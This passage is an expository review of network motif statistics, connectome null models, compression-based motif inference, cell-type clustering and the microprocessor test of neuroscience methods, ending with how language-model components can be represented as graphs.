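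A stricter null model can give a longer list of motifs. In *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023) tested the connectome of a fruit fly larva's right mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory, against four null models: an Erdős–Rényi model, a model that kept each neuron's degrees, and a version of each that also kept reciprocity. They found more apparent motifs with the two models that kept reciprocity than with the other two. One possible reason is that extra constraints make motif counts vary less across the random networks, which increases the Z-score of any difference that remains.

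### Randomising a graph by swapping connections

The usual way to preserve degrees is to swap the targets of two connections, as Milo and colleagues did for the worm, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. The program rejects any swap that would connect a neuron to itself or duplicate an existing connection.

Ordinary swaps destroy two-way pairs. If A and B connect to each other, the swap above removes A→B and leaves only B→A. In a sparse graph, later swaps rarely create new two-way pairs. Bénichou and colleagues therefore used two kinds of swap to preserve reciprocity. One exchanges partners between two-way pairs. The other exchanges the targets of one-way connections, unless that would create a new two-way pair.

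Swaps can preserve cell types in a similar way. In *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, Therianos (2026) divided a larva's neurons into 18 types and allowed a swap only if the two source neurons shared a type and the two target neurons shared a type. This keeps the number of connections from each type to each other type fixed.

The number of swaps also matters. Each swap moves two connections, so after s swaps per connection, a given connection has roughly an e^(−2s) chance of never having moved. About 67% of the original connections remain in place after 0.2 swaps per connection, and almost none after five. There is no general rule for how many swaps make the random graphs effectively independent of the original. Bénichou and colleagues used 100 per connection and list earlier work that used 0.2, three and six.

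### Can distance alone create motifs?

Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network motifs"*, objected that motifs can arise solely because neurons are more likely to connect to near neighbours. Degree-preserving swaps ignore position and can join neurons at opposite ends of the animal, so the random graphs lack the local clusters that any spatially organised network would have.

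Suppose 100 neurons form ten separate clusters of ten, and each neuron has a 50% chance of connecting to any other neuron in its cluster. The network has on average 10 × (10 × 9 × 8) × 0.5³ = 900 feed-forward loops, including those inside denser patterns. The formula for random graphs with the same degrees gives about 72. The loop would appear to be a very strong motif, even though the connections within each cluster were random and nothing selected the loop for a function.

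Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science*, in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. The direction of the connections can help test the objection, because a rule based only on distance favors no direction. In the clustered example, this rule produces 300 three-node cycles, compared with about 30 in random graphs with the same degrees. Feedforward loops are also over-represented, and there are three for every cycle, the ratio expected if a coin toss decided the direction of each connection in a fully connected trio.

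The fly's wiring had 14 loops for every cycle, and distance alone cannot explain that ratio. Something else must favour the loop, such as a general flow of signals from sensory to motor neurons. Distance could still explain much of the excess of both patterns. Lin and colleagues' figures imply that two fly neurons within 50 microns of each other are roughly 80 times as likely to connect as two that are farther apart.

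No standard test has resolved the objection. *Network motifs and their origins* (Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup, 2019) defines motifs by comparison with "compatible randomized networks", which leaves open which properties have to match. Bénichou and colleagues say their own null models still lack two important features, physical space and groups of similarly connected neurons. Preserving distance in the null model would probably matter more in some brains than in others. Therianos cites evidence that straight-line distance poorly predicts which individual neurons connect in the fly larva.

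### Testing nearly 10,000 patterns at once

Even with a suitable null model, a large census will produce some false motifs by chance. There are 9,576 types of connected subgraph with three to five nodes. If a researcher tests each one at the 1% level in a graph with no real motifs, about 96 will pass.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The worm's feed-forward loop had a Z-score of 3.7. If the random counts follow a bell curve, the chance of a score at least that high is about 0.0001. After correction for the 13 three-node types, the p-value is about 0.0014, which is still convincing. After correction for all 9,576 types, the p-value is 1, and the same loop is no longer significant.

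Very small p-values are also difficult to measure. Showing directly that a count is rarer than one in a thousand requires more than a thousand random graphs. Bénichou and colleagues estimate that an exact test of all five-node types would need about a million random graphs, with a full census of each. Most researchers instead calculate the p-value from the Z-score, assuming that the random counts follow a bell curve. This is often a poor approximation, especially so far into the tail.

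The counts also depend on one another. A graph with unusually many fully connected groups of five neurons will also have many fully connected groups of three and four. A list of 500 significant patterns may therefore reflect only a few features of the wiring, and testing each pattern separately doesn't show which ones matter most.

### Motifs as a way to compress the graph

Bénichou and colleagues deal with these problems by looking for the shortest exact description of the graph. A pattern counts as a motif if naming it and listing where it occurs takes less information than listing its connections separately. Their method considers all the patterns together, so a pattern that only repeats what another already covers does not shorten the description further.

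The link between description and probability comes from information theory. If a model gives a graph G the probability P(G), the best code for that model describes the graph in −log₂ P(G) bits. For example, ten bits are enough to pick out one graph from 1,024 equally likely ones. The description must also include the model's settings θ, such as the list of degrees, so the total length is

L(G, θ) = −log₂ P_θ(G) + L(θ)

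A degree-preserving model allows fewer graphs than an Erdős–Rényi model, so it takes fewer bits to identify one of them, but the description must also list the degrees. The total description is shorter only if fixing the degrees saves more bits than listing them takes. Researchers can therefore use the same calculation to choose the null model as well as the motifs.

Consider a worm graph in their data with 309 nodes and 2,955 connections. With an Erdős–Rényi code, it takes about 19,000 bits, or 6.4 bits per connection. To shorten the description, the method repeatedly contracts small subgraphs:

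1. A census lists every subgraph with three to five nodes and where it occurs.
2. The program draws a random batch of subgraphs of each type and calculates how many bits it would save by contracting each one. Contraction replaces the whole subgraph with a single "supernode" that takes over all its outside connections.
3. The program contracts the subgraph that saves the most, or costs the least if none saves anything. Later contractions cannot reuse its neurons.
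4. It repeats this until no suitable subgraphs remain, then returns to the point at which the description was shortest. The subgraphs contracted by then are the inferred motifs.
5. It runs the search 100 times with each of the four null models as the code for the contracted graph, and compares the results with the same four models without motifs. The shortest description of all is the final answer.

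The total length has four parts, which describe the list of motifs, the contracted graph, which nodes are supernodes and of which type, and the details needed to rebuild the original graph exactly. These details include which neuron occupies each position in a motif and which of the motif's neurons each outside connection reaches.

Dense, symmetrical patterns save the most bits. A fully connected group of five neurons has 20 connections, which would take about 130 bits to describe at the worm graph's average rate. Its neurons are interchangeable, so the code needs no bits to specify their positions. A feed-forward loop has only three connections, which would take about 19 bits, and the code needs log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits to specify which neuron is in which position. Naming either pattern takes log₂ 9,576 ≈ 13 bits in total, however many copies there are. Each connection between an ordinary neuron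 and a five-neuron supernode also needs about 2.3 bits to specify which of the five it involves. These figures are only a guide, because each contraction also changes the number of bits needed to describe the rest of the graph.

The number of bits saved also limits how easily chance could produce the result. Suppose the graph really came from a null model P₀, and a different model describes it in K fewer bits. The probability of a saving that large is at most 2^(−K):

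p ≤ 2^(−K)

The ratio P_θ(G)/P₀(G) averages at most 1 over graphs drawn from P₀, so the probability that it reaches 2^K is at most 2^(−K). A saving of 10 bits therefore gives a p-value below 0.001, and a saving of 20 bits gives a p-value below 0.000001, without generating any random graphs.

This guarantee requires P₀ to be one fixed model. A degree-preserving null is a family of models, which statisticians call a composite null, with one model for each possible list of degrees. Researchers use the one that matches the observed graph. Bénichou and colleagues warn that the bound may then not be conservative, so the true p-value could be larger than 2^(−K).

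The bound also applies only to the null models in the comparison, and none of them includes distance. In the example of ten clusters, motifs could shorten the description because neighbours form dense groups. Compression would correctly detect the groups but would not show whether anything besides closeness produced them.

### Tests on graphs with known answers

Bénichou and colleagues first checked the method on random graphs without motifs. They generated graphs from each of the four null models, using the size and other properties of the larva's right mushroom body (198 neurons and 6,499 connections). They searched these graphs for motifs both by compression and by conventional tests with a Bonferroni correction.

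The conventional tests found almost no false motifs when their null model was the one that had generated the graph. With a different null model, they could find a considerable number, even after the correction. Compression identified the right model every time and found no false motifs. But the right model was always among its four options, so this test doesn't show how well it works on graphs with structure that all four leave out.

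In the opposite test, they planted copies of a known five-node pattern in random graphs and checked whether the method recovered them. The patterns tested included a fully connected group and an "hourglass" with 40% of the possible connections. The method found a pattern more reliably if the pattern had many copies and was much denser than the surrounding graph. Results were similar for graphs with 100 and 300 nodes. The method could therefore miss a sparse pattern such as the feed-forward loop, even if it recurs in a connectome and is useful.

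### What compression finds in connectomes

Bénichou and colleagues applied the method to 24 maps from four kinds of animal. In the table, "total saving" compares the best description with an Erdős–Rényi code, and "saving from motifs" compares it with the best description without motifs.

| Connectome | Nodes | Connections | Total saving (bits) | Saving from motifs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly larva, whole brain | 2,952 | 110,140 | 149,521 | 28,793 |
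| Adult fly, right mushroom body | 4,513 | 247,863 | 429,773 | 13,657 |
| Adult fly, right lateral horn | 3,008 | 100,914 | 109,473 | 583 |
| Adult fly, right antennal lobe | 761 | 36,901 | 76,007 | 61 |
| Worm, hermaphrodite nervous system | 309 | 2,955 | 2,167 | 286 |
| Worm, whole hermaphrodite | 454 | 4,841 | 7,605 | 2,661 |
| Worm, eight maps of the head ganglia | 187–222 | 856–2,488 | 354–1,562 | No motifs found |

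Motifs account for 19% of the total saving in the larval brain but less than 0.1% in the adult antennal lobe. Taken at face value, a saving of 61 bits would still mean a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸, so the antennal lobe result may well be statistically secure. But motifs describe almost nothing about the antennal lobe's wiring that degrees and two-way connections do not.

The eight worm maps without motifs cover the head ganglia, the clusters of neurons that serve as the worm's brain, from hatching to adulthood. Degrees and reciprocity described these maps best. Bénichou and colleagues think the maps' small size is probably not why they found no motifs, because size had little effect in the planted-motif tests. They did find motifs in the more complete worm maps, which agrees with earlier work.

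The savings are minimum estimates of what motifs could achieve, because the search takes the best available step each time, which does not guarantee the best final set. In the two largest searches, those of the larval brain and the adult mushroom body, the program also kept only about 1% of the subgraphs because of storage limits.

The motifs were mostly dense. The two most common were fully connected groups of three and five neurons, each found in about half of the connectomes. The motifs' density generally explained how many cycles they contained, as well as most of their two-way connections. Density was therefore their clearest shared property, and it would also result if neurons tended to connect to near neighbours.

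### Rewiring a connectome and running it

Researchers can also simulate a connectome, rewire it and see whether its behaviour changes. This tests whether the exact wiring matters. But swapping most of the connections changes many properties at once, so it cannot show that a particular motif is responsible.

A study of fly vision shows how much the choice of random graph matters. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a simulated visual system with 45,669 nodes and 1,513,231 connections to report which way a visual edge was moving. The table gives the differences between the real wiring and the random graphs after five training steps. Positive numbers mean the real wiring had lower error or lower activity.

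| Starting weights | What the random graph kept | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a model already trained on the real wiring | Number of connections | 0.1841 | 1.2056 |
| The same random start for both | Number of connections | −0.0020 | 0.0323 |
| The same random start for both | Degrees | 0.0003 | −0.0106 |

The original comparison was unfair because the random graph began with weights suited to the real wiring. Starting both graphs from the same random weights removed the real wiring's advantage in error and almost all of its advantage in activity. Preserving degrees in the random graph removed the small remaining difference in activity. Five rewired graphs, each tested with three sets of random starting weights, gave similar results.

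The wiring may still matter. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, so an advantage that takes longer to develop would not appear. Dhiman also made only 0.17 swaps per connection in the rewired graphs, which would leave about 70% of the original connections in place. The conclusion about the starting weights is much more secure because it does not depend on those swaps.

Therianos simulated the larval fly brain without any training, using 2,825 neurons and 109,438 connections. At each step, a neuron added up its inputs, weighted by synapse count, and passed the sum through a function that limits its size. Therianos compared the real wiring with 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's degrees and total outgoing weight, as well as the overall set of connection strengths.

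Rewiring hardly changed some properties. One measure compares a network's largest single-step amplification with its long-run amplification. It was 1.325 for the real wiring, 1.309 ± 0.007 for the rewired versions and 2.079 for an unstructured random network. The rewiring method partly accounts for this agreement, because the total outgoing weights help limit how much a network can amplify its input.

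The input's route through the network changed much more. When Therianos stimulated 80 input neurons, 19.9% of the real network became active, compared with an average of 66.8% of the rewired versions. In rewired versions that also kept the connections between cell types, the figure was 39.2%. Connections between cell types therefore account for a little over half of the difference, and the rest depends on which individual neurons connect. The difference was largest in the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, where 6.5% were active with the real wiring and 95% with the rewiring that kept cell-type connections.

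Motifs may contribute to this effect, but so may other features that the rewiring disrupted. It reduced the share of reciprocated connections from 26.1% to 2.5% and the number of triangles from 695,611 to about 213,000. Therianos also tested reciprocity, clustering, communities and the input routes separately, and found that no single one was responsible for keeping activity confined.

Stricter checks overturned two of Therianos's other findings. In one, the connections into the Kenyon cells seemed to spread smell signals over more dimensions than any of 30 rewired versions did, but that result came from the best of three runs. The three runs averaged 1.420, well within the range of the rewired versions (1.367 ± 0.080), and Therianos withdrew the claim that the exact wiring was responsible.

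Real wiring had a large advantage in a study that trained networks for much longer. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) trained a network wired like the male fly's nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25,582,938 connections, to add two numbers with a sum of at most 100. Training adjusted the strength of every connection. On sums left out of training, the real graph averaged 92.77% correct over four runs, and degree-preserving rewired graphs averaged 67.93% over eight. Every run on the real graph scored at least 78.79%, higher than the best rewired run at 72.47%.

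In a second task, a network had to match simulated sensations on a fly's legs with sentences that described them in the right order. In the main comparison, the real graph scored 71.35%, while 20 rewired graphs averaged 46.56% and none exceeded 58.85%. The real graph also outperformed the rewired graphs in three other arrangements of the network's input and output neurons.

These results are hard to compare directly with Dhiman's. Cho and colleagues trained more than 25 million separate connection strengths, while the network in the vision study had only 734 trainable values, shared among its connections. Cho and colleagues also made five swaps per connection, leaving 0.6% of the original connections.

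Their rewiring also cut the share of connections with a partner running in the opposite direction, from 29.89% in the fly to about 0.52%. Such two-way connections let neurons pass activity back and forth, which could help a network hold information while it works through a task. The average path from sensory neurons to output neurons also became shorter, from 2.55 connections to 1.38. The experiment shows that something beyond degrees is useful, but not whether it is larger motifs, two-way pairs or path lengths. Cho and colleagues suggest using null models that preserve these properties, and the swaps that Bénichou and colleagues used would preserve the share of two-way connections.

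Researchers can also add motifs to a random network instead of removing them from a real one. Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, simulated 1,000 neurons driven by random noise and measured how regularly they fired together. Hubs raised the peak score on this measure much more than motifs did. Adding five kinds of motif, while keeping the total number of synapses the same, raised it from 26.2 to 29 in a network without hubs and from 72.0 to 74.1 in one with hubs.

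The connections inside the motifs were also four times as strong as the others at the start, which alone could have caused the improvement. Jagdev and colleagues checked this by rewiring the motifs' internal connections, and coherence fell overall. But when they rewired only the feed-forward loops or the bi-parallels, both of which are motifs in the worm, coherence could increase.

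## Inferring cell types, and testing the method on a microprocessor

A motif search usually ignores the type of neuron at each position in a pattern. Another way to simplify a connectome is to group neurons that connect in similar ways and describe the wiring as rules between groups. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the fly. Photoreceptors in the roughly 800 units of its compound eye send fibres to about 800 L1 cells, which connect to about 800 Mi1 cells. Two rules describe all of this wiring: photoreceptors connect to L1, and L1 connects to Mi1.

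### Block models

The standard tool for finding such groups is the stochastic block model, in which the chance that one neuron connects to another depends only on their groups. Suppose a graph has ten neurons in group X and ten in group Y, with these connection probabilities:

| from / to | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.05 |

There are 100 possible connections from X to Y and 280 others, so the graph should have about 60 + 14 = 74 connections.

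Researchers have to infer the groups from the graph. Suppose an unlabelled neuron connects to six of the ten Y neurons. If it belongs to X, the probability of that exact set of connections is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 0.0012. If it belongs to Y, the probability is 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.000000013. The connections are therefore about 94,000 times as likely if the neuron belongs to X. A fitting program makes this comparison for every neuron while also estimating the probabilities in the table.

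Adding groups always improves the fit, so something has to limit their number. One option is to minimize the description length, which Bénichou and colleagues used for motifs. With a single connection probability for all pairs, the example graph takes about 270 bits to describe. With two groups it takes about 177, plus 20 bits to list each neuron's group and a few more for the probabilities, so the total is still shorter. Giving every neuron its own group would not shorten the description, because the table of probabilities would then be as long as the list of connections.

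The same graph contains many bi-fans (two neurons sharing two targets). The rule from X to Y alone produces about 45 × 45 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 262 of them, counting those inside denser patterns. An Erdős–Rényi graph with 74 connections would have about 42. A motif search against that null model would pick out the bi-fan, although the wiring follows one rule and nothing favours groups of four. (Keeping the degrees would remove much of the excess.)

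### Adding distance and anatomy

An ordinary block model works poorly when neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. Two cells of the same type at opposite ends of a tissue may have no partners in common, so the model tends to put them in different groups. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, designed a model that separates the effect of type from the effect of distance. It has four parts:

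1. **Types.** Each cell belongs to one type, and the number of types is unknown. Before looking at the data, the model gives a cell a chance of joining an existing type in proportion to that type's size, and a smaller chance of starting a new one. If nine cells form groups of six and three, and the setting that controls new types is 1, the tenth cell has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller and a 10% chance of starting its own.
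2. **Connections.** Each pair of types has its own rule for how the chance of a connection falls with distance.
3. **Cell bodies.** Each type has a typical depth in the tissue, with some spread around it.
4. **Synapses.** Each type has a profile of the depths at which its synapses lie, with up to three peaks.

The rule for connections is

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + e^((d − μ)/λ))

where d is the distance between two cells, μ is the distance at which the probability is halfway between its limits, and λ sets how gradually it falls. The lower limit, p_min, allows for errors in the data. For example, if μ is 30 microns, λ is 5 microns, and the limits are 0.02 and 0.9, the chance of a connection is 80% at 20 microns, 46% at 30 and 3.6% at 50. Another pair of types could have a much larger μ and connect across the whole tissue.

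No computer could try every way of sorting hundreds of cells, so Jonas and Kording used Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible answers that spends more time on the more probable ones. Each round updates the type of every cell, then the distance rule for every pair of types, then the settings that apply to the whole model. For the first 900 rounds, the program also accepts unlikely answers more readily, which helps the walk escape poor solutions, but this effect shrinks as the rounds go on. The program records the result after 100 more rounds. Jonas and Kording repeated this from at least 20 random starting points. The output is the probability that any two cells share a type, which shows where the sorting is uncertain.

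### Results in the retina and the worm

The main test used 950 cells from a mouse retina. The input was the area of contact between each pair of cells, which only approximates their synapses. After eight hours of computing, the model had sorted the cells into types that closely matched the anatomists' broad classes: bipolar cells, narrow and wider amacrine cells, and ganglion cells, which send signals to the rest of the brain. It found fewer types than the anatomists' 71 because it often merged types they had separated.

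Jonas and Kording also hid a tenth of the possible connections at a time and used the model to predict which ones existed. The score is the chance that a real connection gets a higher predicted probability than an absent one. The model scored around 0.9, but so did several other models. One of these, which represents cells as points in an abstract space, predicted connections reasonably well, but its groups disagreed sharply with the anatomists' types. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right groups.

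Agreement with anatomists is also an imperfect test, because agreement was highest when the model used cell depth and synapse depth as well as connections and distance, and anatomists use much of the same information. The retina result shows that a program can reproduce expert judgement without labelled examples, but not that connections alone determine a cell's type.

The model sorted 279 worm neurons using both their chemical and electrical connections. The groups corresponded roughly to sensory neurons, motor neurons and interneurons, but the model again merged many known types. It also produced a group, made up mostly of two kinds of motor neuron, that Jonas and Kording found hard to explain.

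### Where the model fails

The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' concerns alongside the paper. The reviewers considered the paper a potentially major advance but worried that it was "too good to be true", and asked when the method fails. They asked what would happen if a tissue had structure but no distinct types, as some researchers have proposed for the cortex, and whether the small size of the retina sample, which cuts off many cells' branches, could distort the result. They also doubted that the worm groups were as uniform as the first draft claimed. Jonas and Kording toned down that claim, added a measure of uniformity and ran new simulations.

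The simulations used graphs generated in four ways, with ten graphs of each kind. The model did well when cells had distinct types, whether or not distance mattered. When each cell could belong to several groups at once, it greatly overestimated the number of types, because it created one for each combination. It did poorly when cells varied continuously, because it divided them into types that did not exist. Jonas and Kording expected real cell types to be distinct for biological reasons, but the model cannot confirm this, because it returns types even when cells vary continuously.

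In a separate simulation, cutting out a small piece of tissue could hide a real effect of distance but did not create a false one. The ordinary block model, given only the connections, found too many types, each confined to a small neighbourhood.

### Cell typing in fly and mouse connectomes

Recent fly connectomes are far larger, and researchers assign their cell types by combining human judgement with clustering. Matsliah and colleagues sorted about 38,500 neurons of the fly's right optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision, into 227 types. Human analysts first proposed types from the neurons' shapes. A program then listed how many synapses each neuron receives from each type and sends to each type, and grouped neurons with similar lists. The researchers split or merged types, recomputed the lists and repeated the process.

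Matsliah and colleagues compared the lists using the weighted Jaccard distance. For each partner type, this takes the smaller and the larger of two neurons' synapse counts. The distance is 1 minus the ratio of the summed smaller counts to the summed larger counts. If two neurons receive (10, 5, 0) and (8, 6, 0) synapses from three types, their distance is 1 − 13/16, or about 0.19. A neuron that receives (0, 5, 10) is at a distance of 1 − 5/25 = 0.8 from the first. Neurons at opposite ends of the optic lobe can have nearly identical lists, because synapses are counted by partner type rather than by individual partner. This avoids much of the problem that physical distance causes for an ordinary block model, if the initial types are good enough.

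The result replaces a table of 38,500 rows and columns with one of 227. When Matsliah and colleagues reassigned each neuron to the closest type, almost all kept their original type. On average, a combination of five partner types was enough to identify a neuron's type. These checks show that the types are consistent, though both use the same connections that defined the types.

Comparing cell types with those from a second brain provides a more independent check. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, labelled 8,453 types across the whole fly brain and compared them with types proposed earlier from the hemibrain, which came from another fly. They could match nearly all the hemibrain's neurons by shape, but could not reliably find about one-third of its proposed types. They therefore defined a type as a group of cells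 that resemble cells in a different brain more closely than they resemble any others in their own. This guards against the failure in the simulations, because an arbitrary boundary through a continuum is unlikely to fall in the same place in two animals.

*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* sorts around 53,000 neurons from a male fly into 732 types. That is similar to the total of Matsliah and colleagues' 227 types plus about 500 that link the optic lobe to the rest of the brain. The types in the male fly vary greatly in size, with 60 of them containing about three-quarters of the neurons.

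Researchers cannot yet do this for a whole mouse brain, which has about 100 million neurons by Schlegel and colleagues' estimate. The largest reconstructions cover around a cubic millimetre of cortex. Many neurons there have partners outside the sample, so the lists of their partners' types are incomplete. Researchers therefore rely more on features that fit inside the sample, such as the shape of the cell body and the branches near it, and use connections to refine the types.

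A description of the wiring can also be shortened without using types. Li, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables*, trained a neural network to compress pieces of the fly's visual wiring, each with up to 100 neurons, into short lists of numbers and then generate similar graphs. Compared with graphs from four other methods, its graphs matched the real ones best on clustering and tied for best on degrees, but they did worse than two of the others on the positions that neurons occupy in small subgraphs. A compact description can therefore reproduce a graph's general properties and still lose the patterns that a motif search counts.

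### A chip as a test animal

In all these cases, researchers judge the groups against anatomy or another brain, because nobody has a complete account of how the tissue computes. Engineers do have such an account for a computer chip. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) is a thought experiment in which neuroscientists record from a computer and study damaged machines. They learn which parts the display and disks depend on, but not how the computer works.

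In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

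Jonas and Kording compared their results with what a computer engineering student would learn. The processor reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that turn other parts on or off. Numbers pass from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A satisfactory analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

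### What the wiring analysis recovered

For the wiring analysis, Jonas and Kording used their 2015 model on the region that contains three of the chip's registers, called X, Y and S. A transistor has three terminals, so they built six tables of connections, one for each ordered pair of different terminals, and sorted the transistors using all six together. The groups had recognisable roles:

| Group | Role on the chip |
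|---|---|
| Clocked transistors | Hold a stored value |
| Two groups with a terminal connected to ground | Mostly act as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1 |
| Transistors between the registers and a shared data line | Control whether a register takes in a value or sends one out |
| Transistors linked to the arithmetic unit | Control that unit |

This is a success for a method that used only connections and positions. Designers reuse standard arrangements of transistors, and the model found some of them without being given a description of them.

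But the model produced only the groups. Jonas and Kording identified the groups' roles from the chip's original schematics, and they had chosen a region whose structure engineers already understood. A neuroscientist studying an unfamiliar tissue would have the groups but not the roles listed in the table's right-hand column.

The groups are also not types in the biological sense, because all the transistors are physically of one kind and the groups are separated by a mixture of local wiring and position in the larger circuit. Jonas and Kording call the result "superficially impressive" and far from an explanation of how the processor works. A block model has one level, with groups and the rules between them, so it cannot show that certain transistors form a gate or that certain gates form an adder. It also cannot show the order in which signals pass through the circuit, or which program the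 chip is running, since the same wiring runs all three games.

The wiring map was much more useful than this analysis of it. Engineers know how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the connections were enough to simulate the entire chip. A brain connectome does not include an equally exact account of how each neuron responds.

### Damage and recordings

The other methods were not much more informative. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game produced its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

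Recordings of the chip's activity produced similar false leads. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence each other showed correctly that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, some of which tracked the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. These signals exist, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

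Some of these failures came from the experiments as well as the methods. Jonas and Kording observed only the start of three games, and they acknowledge that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. These limits don't explain the failures of the wiring analysis, because it doesn't depend on what the chip is doing.

### Critics and defenders

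Neuroscientists disagreed about the study before its publication. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some people at a workshop admired the idea, while others said it took the analogy too far and attacked a straw man.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A processor gives the same response to the same input, whereas a brain's responses vary. Brains have many redundant circuits that can compensate for damage, and their connections change as they learn. A chip also runs separate software on fixed hardware, while Sejnowski argued that a brain's hardware and software are the same thing. On this view, methods that work on one system may not work on the other.

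Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic. He told Science News that the paper expressed a view many thoughtful researchers held but had not stated openly, that current methods might never explain how the brain computes. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute welcomed the paper's "message of humility".

Jonas and Kording had anticipated much of the criticism. They accept that brains are noisier, slower and far more parallel, and that a typical neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic and every part is open to experiment. This is a good response to the objection that brains are more complicated, but it does not fully address Sejnowski's point about redundancy and learning. Some methods may work better on a brain because it is organised differently.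 For example, if neurons of one type have similar functions throughout a tissue, grouping them explains more than grouping transistors does.

Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules, as the processor does. If it does not, a method's failure to find the chip's hierarchy matters less for neuroscience.

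The proposal to test methods on known systems has been less controversial. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the same practice for research on tinnitus and notes that computational neuroscientists already test new methods on artificial data with known properties.

### From a designed system to a learned one

The chip is most useful as a counterexample to the general claim that a complete wiring diagram and a good clustering method are enough to explain how a system computes. We cannot infer from it how often the same approach will fail in brains. In the fly, according to Matsliah and colleagues, rules of connection between cell types have already been essential for understanding vision. Fly researchers also had decades of experiments on how flies see motion, so they knew what kind of computation to look for. Jonas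 and Kording similarly say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

The result is less informative about motif counts, because Jonas and Kording did not compare the frequency of small subgraphs with random graphs. It also does not show how any of these methods would perform on a trained artificial network. Engineers laid out the 6502 from standard parts, whereas training adjusts a network's weights without a plan for which parts should do what. Researchers can inspect and experiment on a trained network as freely as on the simulated chip, but they have no schematic to check the answer against.

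Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran similar damage experiments on a system closer to this case. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that played Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time, then in many combinations.

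Removing parts one at a time gave contradictory results. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself hurt the score more than removing any other single part.

For the combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each part's Shapley value, its average effect on the score when added to different sets of the other parts. Suppose either of two parts is enough for a score of 100, and with neither the score is zero. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both seem useless, but each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network, mainly because of its connection to itself. The number of possible combinations doubles with every part added, so they tested 1,000 random orderings of the parts instead of every combination.

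## How a trained network can be turned into a graph

Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network was small enough for them to treat every neuron and connection as a separate part. A language model has far more parts, and researchers can divide it up in several ways, with no anatomy to show which is right. They have to choose one before they can count motifs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model has 234 components if each attention head and each whole MLP layer counts as one, and 239,616 MLP neurons. If the nodes are learned features, about 10,700 to 31,100 of them get a non-zero score for their influence on any one example.

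### Five kinds of graph

| Nodes | What an edge means | Does it depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | The weight from a neuron to one in the next layer | No |
| Attention heads | How strongly a later head can read what an earlier head writes | No |
| Features, across all inputs | The virtual weight from one feature to another | No |
| Features active on one prompt | The source feature's activation times its weight to the target | Yes |
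| Components of the weights | The virtual weight between two components | The weight does not, but the set of active components does |

*Visualizing Weights* measures links between neurons more than one layer apart by multiplying the weight matrices between them and ignoring the nonlinear steps. This can hide a real link. For example, InceptionV1 has boundary detectors that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail, whichever side each is on. A neuron two layers earlier may excite a detector in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other. The two effects cancel in the product, so the neurons appear unconnected.

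The usual measure of connection between attention heads is based on virtual weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) calculates a version of this measure, the coupling coefficient, for whole language models and describes the result as potential connectivity. A high value means that a later head could respond to an earlier one, not that it does so on a particular text. The earlier head can affect what the later head copies, or either side of the comparison that determines which positions the later head attends to. A pair of heads can therefore have three kinds of edge. Since a feed-forward loop has three edges, a loop of heads has 3³ = 27 versions.

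For features, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the direct effect of one feature on a later one as

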